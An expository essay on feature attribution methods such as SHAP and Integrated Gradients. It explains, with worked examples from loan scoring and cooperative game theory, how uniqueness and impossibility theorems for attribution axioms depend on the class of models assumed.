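# How the assumed class of models affects axiomatic arguments for interpretability methods

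## Attribution methods, their axioms and the models they quantify over

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a model and one input, and gives each feature of the input (an applicant's income, a pixel, a word) a number for its share in the output. Two of the most common methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their inventors listed axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable method ought to meet, and argued that only one method, or one family of methods, meets them all. Other researchers have proved that no method can meet certain lists of axioms. Both kinds of theorem depend on the model class, which is the set of models for which the axioms have to hold.

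### A loan score with two features

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) illustrates attribution with a model that makes loan decisions. Suppose such a model uses only two features, income in thousands and years in the current job, and computes the score as 2 × income + 10 × years. An applicant with an income of 50 and four years in the job scores 140. A typical applicant, with an income of 30 and one year in the job, scores 70. The attribution divides the 70-point difference between the features, giving 40 to income and 30 to years in the job. These numbers depend on which applicant is used for comparison. If the typical applicant also earned 50, income would get zero.

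There is little to dispute in that case, because the two features contribute separately to the score. Suppose instead that the model gives one point to applicants who have both a steady income ($x_1=1$) and a clean repayment record ($x_2=1$), and no points to anyone else, so that $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. Our applicant scores one point more than someone who has neither, but removing either feature removes the whole point. One could credit each feature with the whole point, credit each with half, or credit whichever came second. Knowing the full formula doesn't determine which of these to choose.

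Attributions for a trained network are harder to check, because there is usually no correct attribution to compare them with. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth": the features that actually determine the label, and the features that influence the model's output, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible. Attribution methods are normally meant to identify the second. The obvious way to measure a feature's influence is to remove it and observe the output, but removing a feature from natural data means replacing it with another value, which may produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore use artificial images, tables and time series, built so that they can remove a component cleanly. For other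 data, researchers have many indirect tests. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, which they take as a sign that researchers don't agree on how to judge an explanation. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, start from the same difficulty, that one prediction can have many competing and even contradictory explanations.

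Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, because the empirical tests then in use could not isolate the quality of an attribution method. One test scrambles the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. But scrambled images look unnatural, and the score may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like them. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This penalizes a method when the network really does use the background, such as a leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan et al. found no test that could distinguish between an artifact of the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. They therefore asked what properties a good method should have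 and used those properties as their starting point.

### Models, baselines and methods

Write $f$ for a model with $n$ input features and a single number as output. (If a classifier has many outputs, pick one, such as the score for "cat".) Write $\mathcal F$ for the model class, $x$ for the input to explain, and $x'$ for the baseline, the reference input to which the method compares it. An attribution method is then a map

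$$A:(x,x',f)\;\mapsto\;\big(A_1(x,x',f),\dots,A_n(x,x',f)\big)\in\mathbb R^n,\qquad f\in\mathcal F,$$

where $A_i$ is the share of feature $i$. This is close to the set-up of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, who are unusually explicit about $\mathcal F$. They work with two classes. One contains the real-analytic functions, which are smooth enough to equal their own Taylor series around every point. The other contains the feed-forward neural networks that one can build from real-analytic layers and ReLU layers, which have kinks.

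The method $A$ takes both the model and the input as arguments. It is therefore a single rule for the whole class of models, fixed before we consider any particular network, and the axioms are conditions on that rule.

The baseline represents the absence of the features. For image models it is often a black image, and for text models an embedding of zeros. The choice of baseline also determines what the attribution explains. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant may want a baseline that shares the applicant's age, so that the method attributes the rejection only to things the applicant can change. Some methods use a distribution $\mu$ of baselines, such as the training data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines every method this way and treats a single baseline as the special case in which $\mu$ puts all its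 mass on one point. For a general $\mu$, the average output $\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$ replaces $f(x')$, the output at a single baseline.

### The axioms

*Completeness*, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the attributions to add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x,x',f)=f(x)-f(x')\qquad\text{for all } f\in\mathcal F.$$

The usual reason for requiring completeness is that it gives attributions a unit. An attribution of 40 means that the feature raised the score by 40 points, and the attributions together account for the whole difference from the baseline score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the score as a quantity, as insurers do when setting premiums, and not just to pick the top label. They also use a related condition, *sensitivity(a)*, which requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution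 if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

*Dummy* concerns features that the model ignores. If changing $z_i$ never changes $f(z)$, whatever the other features are, then

$$A_i(x,x',f)=0.$$

Without it, an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex could conclude that it does even if the model never reads that field.

*Linearity* requires that for all $f,g\in\mathcal F$ and all numbers $\alpha,\beta$

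$$A(x,x',\alpha f+\beta g)=\alpha A(x,x',f)+\beta A(x,x',g).$$

The standard argument for linearity uses an ensemble, a model that averages the outputs of several others. If the bank's score is the mean of two models' scores, it seems natural that income's share of that score should be the mean of its shares in the two models. Additivity is the version without weights, $A(x,x',f+g)=A(x,x',f)+A(x,x',g)$. Linearity is a cross-model axiom because it relates the attribution of one model to the attributions of others, whereas completeness and dummy can each be checked on one model at a time. Linearity also assumes that the method can handle the combined model $\alpha f+\beta g$.

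*Separability* covers models in which the features don't interact, like the first loan score. If $f(z)=\sum_j f_j(z_j)$, then

$$A_i(x,x',f)=A(x_i,x_i',f_i),$$

so each feature gets what it would get if its own function stood alone. Bilodeau and colleagues call this property "linear", though it is a different condition from linearity above. It follows from linearity, dummy and completeness together, provided that the one-feature pieces $f_j$ also belong to the class: linearity splits $f$ into its pieces, dummy removes feature $i$ from every piece but its own, and completeness gives it $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x_i')$ there.

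*Symmetry* is about features with interchangeable roles. Let $z^*$ be $z$ with the values of features $i$ and $j$ swapped. If $f(z)=f(z^*)$ for every $z$, and if $x_i=x_j$ and $x_i'=x_j'$, then

$$A_i(x,x',f)=A_j(x,x',f).$$

Neither the function nor the data distinguishes the two features, so a method that treated them differently would be arbitrary. In the second loan score, $x_1x_2$, the features are interchangeable, and both are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Symmetry therefore makes their shares equal, and completeness makes them sum to 1. Any method that satisfies both axioms on a class containing $x_1x_2$ must give the attributions $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for this input and baseline.

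*Implementation invariance* is the requirement that only the function counts, and not the way a network computes it. If networks $M$ and $N$ compute functions with $f_M(z)=f_N(z)$ for every $z$, then

$$A(x,x',M)=A(x,x',N).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can end at either of two sets of weights that give the same function, and that an explanation shouldn't depend on which. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a method that passes credit back step by step and splits it evenly at each multiplication. This method breaks the axiom on a product of three features, all equal to 1 against a baseline of 0. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the shares are $\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac12$. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14$. Under the definition of $A$ above, the axiom holds automatically, because $A$ receives a function, not the code that computes it.

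### The Shapley value and SHAP

The older of the two main methods comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. A game on a set $N$ of $n$ players is a function $v$ that gives a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of players, with $v(\varnothing)=0$. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with the amount by which the total rises when they join. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a player's average credit over all $n!$ orders:

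$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is just the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

To use this for attribution one treats the features as players, and then has to decide what the model's output is when only some of the features are "present". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take the expected output given the values of the present features:

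$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]-\mathbb E\big[f(X)\big].$$

(The second term only makes $v(\varnothing)$ zero, and has no effect on the Shapley value.) SHAP values are the Shapley values of this game. Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee also offer an approximation that treats the features as independent and draws the absent ones from their overall distribution. A simpler game uses a single baseline and gives absent features their baseline values:

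$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})-f(x').$$

The choice of game can change the attributions a good deal.

For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the single-baseline game has $v(\{1\})=f(1,0)=0$, $v(\{2\})=f(0,1)=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. If feature 1 is added first, it contributes 0 and feature 2 contributes 1, and vice versa. Averaging over the two orders gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, as symmetry and completeness require. SHAP's attributions also depend on the population. If half of all applicants have a steady income and, independently, half have a clean record, the average score is $\tfrac14$. The expected score rises to $\tfrac12$ once either feature is known to be 1, and to 1 once both are. The first feature added therefore contributes $\tfrac14$ and the second $\tfrac12$, so each gets $\tfrac38$ on average. The two shares sum to $\tfrac34$, the difference between this applicant's score and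 the average.

### Path methods and Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value switches each feature from its baseline value to its input value in one jump. Path methods move there continuously and keep count of each feature's contribution on the way. Take a curve $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0)=x'$ and $\gamma(1)=x$. Write $\partial_i f$ for the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, and $\dot\gamma_i$ for the rate at which the curve's $i$-th coordinate changes, and set

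$$A_i^\gamma(x,x',f)=\int_0^1\dot\gamma_i(t)\;\partial_i f\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,dt.$$

At each moment the partial derivative measures how strongly the output responds to feature $i$, and the other factor is the speed at which that feature is moving. Summed over the features, the integrand is the rate of change of $f$ along the curve, so the total is $f(x)-f(x')$ and completeness holds. Integrated Gradients (IG) is the path method that uses the straight line $\gamma(t)=x'+t(x-x')$:

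$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x',f)=\left[\int_0^1\partial_i f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt\right]\cdot(x_i-x_i').$$

The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ consists of the points $(t,t)$, where the derivative of $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2=t$. So $\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1 t\,dt=\tfrac12$, and $\mathrm{IG}_2=\tfrac12$ by symmetry. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this example to show the effect of the baseline. If the baseline is $(1,0)$ instead, only the second feature changes along the path, and IG gives $(0,1)$.

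The path along the edges of the square through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ also gives attributions $(0,1)$, while the path through $(0,1)$ gives attributions $(1,0)$. Their average is the Shapley value of the single-baseline game. In general, this value averages the attributions from $n!$ paths along the edges of the box between baseline and input, whereas IG uses only the diagonal. IG and the Shapley value differ on many functions. The examples in the table below come from Sundararajan and colleagues and from Sundararajan and Najmi, and all use baseline $(0,0)$.

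| Function | Input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value, single baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | $(1,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | $(1,3)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ | $(5,1)$ | $(180,36)$ | $(170,46)$ |

Both methods are complete and symmetric in every row, but symmetry doesn't determine the attributions in the last two, where the features have different values. Two further axioms separate the methods. *Proportionality* requires that when $f$ depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are in the same ratio as the feature values: $A_i x_j=A_j x_i$. In the last row that ratio is 5 to 1, and only IG's attributions match it. *Demand monotonicity* requires that if $f$ never falls as feature $i$ grows, then raising $x_i$ with all else fixed never lowers $A_i$. IG violates this axiom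 in the middle row, where raising $x_1$ from 1 to 4 lowers its attribution from 1 to 0, because $x_2$ is now the smaller number and receives the whole attribution. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac32$. I don't think either axiom is obviously the one to keep, and Sundararajan and colleagues say of the minimum that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

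### ReLU networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. A widely used function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

At any input, each unit of a ReLU network is either on or off. While that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds them, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When a unit switches, the formula changes but the output doesn't jump. A ReLU network therefore computes a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. Conversely, Bilodeau and colleagues cite results showing that a large enough ReLU network can reproduce any such function exactly. For example, the minimum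 in the table can be written as $\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as softplus, aren't piecewise linear, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's class of networks includes them too.

The gradient at the input can't simply be used as the attribution, because the network may be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature network $f(z)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero, which violates sensitivity(a). IG averages the gradient from baseline to input, which gives $\tfrac12$, and multiplies it by the distance 2 to get an attribution of 1.

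Creases can also leave IG undefined. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the straight-line path lies entirely on the crease, where the partial derivatives don't exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore allow a method to be undefined for some combinations of model, input and baseline, and require the axioms only where it is defined.

### Uniqueness and impossibility theorems

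A uniqueness theorem has the form "if a method $A$ satisfies a list of axioms *for all $f$ in $\mathcal F$*, then $A$ is one particular method $A^*$". A full characterization also establishes that $A^*$ satisfies the axioms. The other uniqueness theorems follow the pattern of Shapley's. Sarpong and Commey state Shapley's theorem for a fixed finite set of players and every real-valued $v$ with $v(\varnothing)=0$. The Shapley value is then the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity "for all such $v$".

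In the attribution literature the quantifier often hides in a single word. Sundararajan and colleagues write that path methods are the only ones that "always satisfy" implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, where "always" has to mean for every deep network, a claim that Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, dispute. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness claim for SHAP rests on *consistency*, which begins "for any two models". If feature $i$ adds at least as much in $f'$ as in $f$, whichever other features are present, then its attribution in $f'$ must be at least as large. In terms of the games $v$ and $v'$ that belong to $f$ and $f'$:

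$$v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\ge v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \text{ for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\;\Longrightarrow\; A_i(x,x',f')\ge A_i(x,x',f).$$

Like linearity, this is a cross-model axiom.

An impossibility theorem states that no method $A$ satisfies a given list of conditions *for all $f$ in $\mathcal F$*. Bilodeau and colleagues define a method as complete only if its attributions have the required sum "for all models $f\in\mathcal F$", all baselines and all inputs. Their theorem also requires the attribution to be useful to someone who wants to know how the output behaves near $x$, for instance whether the score would go up with a slightly higher income. They prove that for a rich enough class, no complete and separable method can guarantee this user better results than random guessing. The guarantee must also cover every model in the class that fits the behaviour in question. The result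 depends on the class being rich, since most attribution methods identify linear models correctly. The proof requires the class to contain enough piecewise linear functions, and ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

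## What happens to a theorem when its class of models grows or shrinks

For a fixed list of axioms, let $S(\mathcal C)$ be the set of attribution methods that satisfy them on the class of models $\mathcal C$. An impossibility theorem states that $S(\mathcal C)$ is empty, and a uniqueness theorem states that it has exactly one member. Changing the class affects the two kinds of theorem differently.

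### Restricting a method to fewer models

Suppose that every model in $\mathcal C$ also belongs to a larger class $\mathcal D$. Take a method $A$ that satisfies the axioms on $\mathcal D$, and stop using it on models outside $\mathcal C$. The result, written $A|_{\mathcal C}$, still satisfies the axioms. Completeness held for every $f$ in $\mathcal D$, so it holds for every $f$ in $\mathcal C$. Linearity held whenever $f$, $g$ and $\alpha f+\beta g$ were all in $\mathcal D$, so it holds whenever all three are in $\mathcal C$. In symbols,

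$$\mathcal C\subseteq\mathcal D\;\Longrightarrow\;\{A|_{\mathcal C}:A\in S(\mathcal D)\}\subseteq S(\mathcal C).$$

Four things follow:

- Impossibility passes up. If $S(\mathcal C)$ is empty, so is $S(\mathcal D)$, because any method in $S(\mathcal D)$ would restrict to one in $S(\mathcal C)$.
- Possibility passes down. If some method satisfies the axioms on $\mathcal D$, its restriction satisfies them on $\mathcal C$.
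- Uniqueness does not pass down. If $A^*$ is the only method in $S(\mathcal D)$, its restriction belongs to $S(\mathcal C)$, but $S(\mathcal C)$ may also contain methods that nobody can extend to the rest of $\mathcal D$ without breaking an axiom.
- Uniqueness passes up only in part. If $A^*$ is the only method in $S(\mathcal C)$, then every method in $S(\mathcal D)$ agrees with $A^*$ on the models in $\mathcal C$. On the other models in $\mathcal D$ these methods may differ, and there may be no such methods at all.

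Because impossibility carries over to larger classes, a proof for a few cases can settle infinitely many. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, used this to find theorems by computer. They studied how to extend a ranking of objects to a ranking of sets of those objects, as a voter might need to do when comparing possible ties between candidates. One axiom, dominance, requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding an object worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Another, independence, requires that adding the same new object to two sets never reverses a strict preference between them. Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that no ranking of the sets satisfies both axioms when there are six or more objects. Geist and Endriss proved that, for axioms of a suitable logical form,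 an impossibility for one number of objects holds for every larger number, so their program only had to check small cases. It checked about a million combinations of 20 axioms, with up to eight objects, and found 84 minimal impossibility theorems. One of them disproves an earlier paper's claim that a certain list of axioms was consistent.

Shrinking the class can make an impossibility theorem fail, depending on what is removed. With six objects, according to *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021), dominance and independence become compatible if just one set, that of the two worst objects, is dropped from the ranking. Dropping a set that contains both the best and the worst object doesn't help, because Kannai and Peleg's proof never uses such a set. Similarly, in attribution, someone who objects that trained networks form a narrower class than the one in an impossibility theorem still has to show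 that this narrower class lacks a function the proof needs.

A uniqueness theorem can fail on a smaller class of models even when nobody disputes its axioms. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give an example from cost sharing, where the function is the cost of meeting several people's demands. Friedman and Moulin had proved that, over all cost functions, only the Shapley value with a single baseline satisfies a list of axioms that includes demand monotonicity, which IG violates on $\min(x_1,x_2)$. But Redekop noticed that the cost-sharing form of IG satisfies the whole list when marginal costs rise with demand. On this smaller class, the axioms therefore allow at least two methods, since IG and the Shapley value divide the cost differently for functions such as $(x_1+x_2)^3$. Sun and Sundararajan conclude that a theorem about all cost functions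 may not help someone choose a method for a function they already know.

A uniqueness theorem can also fail when it is applied to a larger class of models. The original argument for path methods used a theorem about cost functions that never decrease as their inputs increase, but a deep network's output can decrease. Lundstrom and colleagues found a counterexample to the theorem in this larger class.

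### Axioms that require something to exist

The restriction argument works for axioms of the form "for all models in the class", but it can fail for an axiom that requires the class to contain something. Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting has such an axiom. It rules out a dictator by requiring that, for each voter, the domain contain some combination of ballots on which the collective ranking differs from that voter's own. This requirement is easier to satisfy on a larger domain, so an impossibility that holds on one domain need not hold on a larger one. *On the Size of Minimum Super Arrovian Domains* (Dasgupta, 1999) uses the term "super Arrovian" for domains where the impossibility does carry over to every larger domain.

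Linearity can include a requirement of this kind implicitly. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn word it, a method that has a value for $f$ and for $g$ must also have one for $\alpha f+\beta g$. Suppose the class consists of one trained network $f$ that isn't constantly zero. A method that explains $f$ would also have to explain $2f$, which isn't in the class, so no method that explains $f$ satisfies the axiom. If linearity is only an equation that must hold when the combined model belongs to the class, then every method on this class satisfies it. On this weaker reading, completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry are all "for all" statements, so the restriction argument applies to them.

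### A ladder of classes

With two features, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the starting class of functions $ax_1+bx_2$ contains the one-feature pieces $ax_1$ and $bx_2$. Linearity, dummy and completeness therefore imply separability, so the attribution must be $(a,b)$ and $S(\mathcal C)$ has exactly one member.

Now add $x_1x_2$ to the class. This function depends on both features, so dummy doesn't apply, and completeness requires only that the two shares sum to 1. Call them $p$ and $1-p$. Then

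$$A(ax_1+bx_2+cx_1x_2)=\big(a+cp,\;\;b+c(1-p)\big),$$

and every real number $p$ gives a method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy. The values $p=0$ and $p=1$ belong to the two paths along the edges of the square. Even $p=7$ satisfies the three axioms, although it gives $x_1x_2$ the attributions $(7,-6)$ when neither feature ever lowers the output. An axiom against negative attributions in such cases would confine $p$ to the range from 0 to 1, but wouldn't pick a value. Symmetry does: as in the second loan score, it makes the two shares equal, so $p=\tfrac12$.

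The number of free values grows quickly with the number of features. A product of $m$ features has $m$ shares with a known sum, so $m-1$ of them are free. For all sums of such products in $k$ features, Sun and Sundararajan count $k2^{k-1}-2^k+1$ free values, which is one for two features, five for three, and 4,097 for ten. At the input $(1,\dots,1)$ with a zero baseline, symmetry fixes all of these values by dividing each product equally among its features.

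Symmetry stops being enough once the class also contains $x_1^2x_2$. Let its shares be $q$ and $1-q$. Swapping the features turns this function into $x_2^2x_1$, which isn't in the class. No function in the class that includes a multiple of $x_1^2x_2$ is symmetric, so the axiom places no condition on $q$. IG gives

$$q=\int_0^1 2t\cdot t\,dt=\tfrac23.$$

The Shapley value gives $q=\tfrac12$, since whichever feature arrives second adds the whole point.

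Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG always divides such a product in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, IG gives the first feature $\tfrac{100}{101}$ of the total, while the Shapley value gives it half. They consider IG's division equitable and equal division naive. In support of their view, a small relative change in $x_1$ near the input changes the output about 100 times as much as the same change in $x_2$. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which is an argument for equal shares, and the four axioms don't determine which division is fairer.

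Enlarging the class further can supply the missing symmetric function without determining $q$. If we add $x_1x_2^2$, with shares $r$ and $1-r$, the class also contains $x_1^2x_2+x_1x_2^2$. This function is symmetric, so its two attributions must be equal: $q+r=2-q-r$, or $r=1-q$. This equation determines $r$ from $q$ but puts no new constraint on $q$.

| Class: all weighted sums of | Left free by completeness, linearity and dummy | Left free once symmetry is added |
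|---|---|---|
| $x_1,\;x_2$ | nothing | nothing |
| $x_1,\;x_2,\;x_1x_2$ | $p$ | nothing ($p=\tfrac12$) |
| $x_1,\;x_2,\;x_1x_2,\;x_1^2x_2$ | $p,\;q$ | $q$ |
| $x_1,\;x_2,\;x_1x_2,\;x_1^2x_2,\;x_1x_2^2$ | $p,\;q,\;r$ | $q$ (and $r=1-q$) |

In the last two rows, $p$ is still $\tfrac12$. The uniqueness result for the second class still constrains every method on the larger classes, but only for functions in the second class.

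Free parameters like this also occur outside attribution. *Bargaining with transfers* (Curello and Jindani, 2025) studies people who choose a joint plan and can compensate one another with money. Its seven axioms, which include efficiency, equal treatment of the players and Shapley's additivity, are satisfied by a family of solutions, one for each number $t\ge 0$. The value of $t$ determines how heavily a solution discounts claims based on inefficient plans.

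### Three ways a class can spoil a uniqueness proof

*An axiom becomes vacuous.* Consider loan scores of the form $ax_1+bx_2$ in which both weights are positive. No feature is ever a dummy, so the dummy axiom rules nothing out. A method that divides the change in score equally between the features then satisfies dummy, as well as completeness, linearity and symmetry. For the first loan score, it would give each feature 35 points, although income accounts for 40 and years in the job for 30. If the class also includes scores that ignore one feature, the dummy axiom excludes this method. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2018) notes that Shapley's axioms likewise fail to characterize his value on strictly monotone games, in which every player always adds something.

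*A function that the proof passes through is missing.* Uniqueness proofs often reach the attribution for one function by way of others. Pintér gives a proof of this kind for a theorem by Peyton Young, who characterized the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and a third axiom. Pintér uses a version called marginality: if a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the player gets the same amount in both. His example has three players who earn nothing alone. The proof goes from the game $v$ to two others:

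| Game | Players 1 and 2 | Players 1 and 3 | Players 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $w$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $z$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three players are interchangeable in $z$, so each gets 1. Player 3 has the same marginal contributions in $w$ as in $z$, so it also gets 1 in $w$. That leaves 3 for players 1 and 2, who are interchangeable in $w$ and get $\tfrac32$ each. Player 2 has the same marginal contributions in $v$ as in $w$, so it also gets $\tfrac32$ in $v$, which is its Shapley value.

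If $w$ or $z$ lies outside the class, this chain breaks. Pintér shows that this happens for some superadditive games with four players. (A game is superadditive if two separate groups never earn less together than apart.) But Young had already proved the theorem for superadditive games with a different proof. So a missing function is a reason to distrust a particular proof on the new class, but it doesn't show that the theorem fails there.

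*The method is undefined for some members.* The usual formula for the Shapley value needs a number for every subset of players. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) points out that the formula has no value if a game leaves some subsets out. IG has a similar gap at creases. If a method must give an answer for every model in the class, one with gaps isn't in $S(\mathcal C)$, so it can't be the only member. The usual remedy is to weaken the theorem. When Lundstrom and colleagues extend their result on path methods from smooth functions to ReLU networks, they cover only the cases in which the method has a value and almost all of its paths spend no time on creases. The axioms may still constrain the answer in other cases. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, symmetry and completeness require $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but IG gives no answer.

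## On which classes of games the Shapley value is unique

Shapley proved his theorem by splitting every game into pieces for which the axioms allow only one answer. The proof works on any class of games that contains enough of these pieces.

### Shapley's proof

A coalition is any set of players. The unanimity game $u_T$ of a coalition $T$ pays 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$, and 0 to every other. In a multiple $c\,u_T$ of this game, players outside $T$ never change the total, so they are dummies and get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. Efficiency makes these amounts add up to $c$, so each member gets $c/|T|$. In attribution, $u_T$ is the game of the product of the features in $T$, with baseline 0 and input 1 for each feature, so this is the argument that gave $x_1x_2$ the shares $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

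Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, in exactly one way:

$$v=\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq N}c_T\,u_T,\qquad c_T=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

Additivity then adds up the shares from the pieces, so that player $i$ gets $\sum_{T\ni i}c_T/|T|$.

Take the three-player game $v$ from the previous section, in which nobody earns anything alone, the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ earn 3, 1 and 2, and all three together earn 3. Its decomposition is

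$$v=3u_{\{1,2\}}+u_{\{1,3\}}+2u_{\{2,3\}}-3u_{\{1,2,3\}}.$$

Player 1 gets $\tfrac32+\tfrac12-1=1$. The same sum gives $\tfrac32$ to player 2 and $\tfrac12$ to player 3.

The proof applies the axioms to the pieces as well as to $v$, so the pieces have to belong to the class. Here one of them is $-3u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, a game in which cooperation loses money. It isn't superadditive, although $v$ is. The remedy is to move it to the other side:

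$$v+3u_{\{1,2,3\}}=3u_{\{1,2\}}+u_{\{1,3\}}+2u_{\{2,3\}}.$$

Every game in the equation is now superadditive, and additivity determines the value of $v$ as before. Shapley's original theorem covered only superadditive games. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) extended it to all games.

Pintér (2009), in *A Shapley-érték axiomatizálásai*, generalized this trick into a condition on classes of games. He calls a game basic if all its non-dummy players are interchangeable, so that dummy, symmetry and efficiency determine its value. Shapley's axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely on a class if, for every game $v$ in it, the class contains basic games whose weighted sum is $v$, as well as every sum of those basic games with non-negative weights. (The class may leave out the game that is zero everywhere.) Unanimity games can serve as the basic games for the class of superadditive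 games, the class of monotone games, and the class of convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. For subadditive games, where disjoint coalitions are worth at least as much apart as together, Pintér uses games in which any coalition with at least one member of $T$ is worth 1.

### Games without dummies

Shapley's axioms characterize his value on monotone games but not, as Pintér remarks, on strictly monotone ones, where every player always adds something. There equal division,

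$$\psi_i(v)=\frac{v(N)}{n},$$

also passes, as it did for loan scores with positive weights, because no player is a dummy. Suppose two players earn 1 and 9 alone and 10 together. Neither affects what the other can earn, yet equal division gives each of them 5. The Shapley value gives them 1 and 9. Any fixed mixture of the two rules also satisfies all four axioms, so there are infinitely many such rules.

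Pintér's condition fails here for the same reason. Without dummies, the players in a basic game are all interchangeable, and no weighted sum of such games can describe players who differ. He finds that Shapley's axioms also fail to single out his value on the strict versions of the convex, superadditive, subadditive and concave classes. (Concave games are the reverse of convex ones.)

Something similar happens when every network in the model class depends at least slightly on every input, as trained networks usually do unless some of their weights are exactly zero. For example, one network might compute $f=x_1+0.001\,x_2$. For the change from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, equal division gives both features 0.5005. To rule out equal division, one must either also require sensible answers for models that ignore a feature or adopt a stronger axiom.

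One candidate is the axiom that a player who adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition gets exactly $c$. On the class of all games, this follows from Shapley's axioms, but on the class of strictly monotone games it is an extra requirement, and it restores uniqueness. Adding a small bonus $\varepsilon$ per player to the game $c\,u_T$, with $c>0$, makes the game strictly monotone. Players outside $T$ add $\varepsilon$ to every coalition, so they get $\varepsilon$, and the members of $T$ share the rest equally. These games can replace the unanimity games in Shapley's proof.

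But the new axiom also constrains nothing if every feature interacts slightly with some other feature, because no feature then adds a constant amount. To constrain the shares in such networks, an axiom has to tolerate small effects. It could, for instance, require a feature's share to lie between its smallest and largest marginal contributions, which rules out 0.5005 for $x_2$.

### Young's axioms

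Young's 1985 theorem assumes efficiency, symmetry (which Pintér calls equal treatment) and strong monotonicity (which Lundberg and Lee call consistency), but not dummy or additivity. In an earlier version, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) observes that the proof also works with a weaker axiom, marginality, in place of strong monotonicity. Marginality requires that a player receive the same share in any two games where its marginal contributions are the same.

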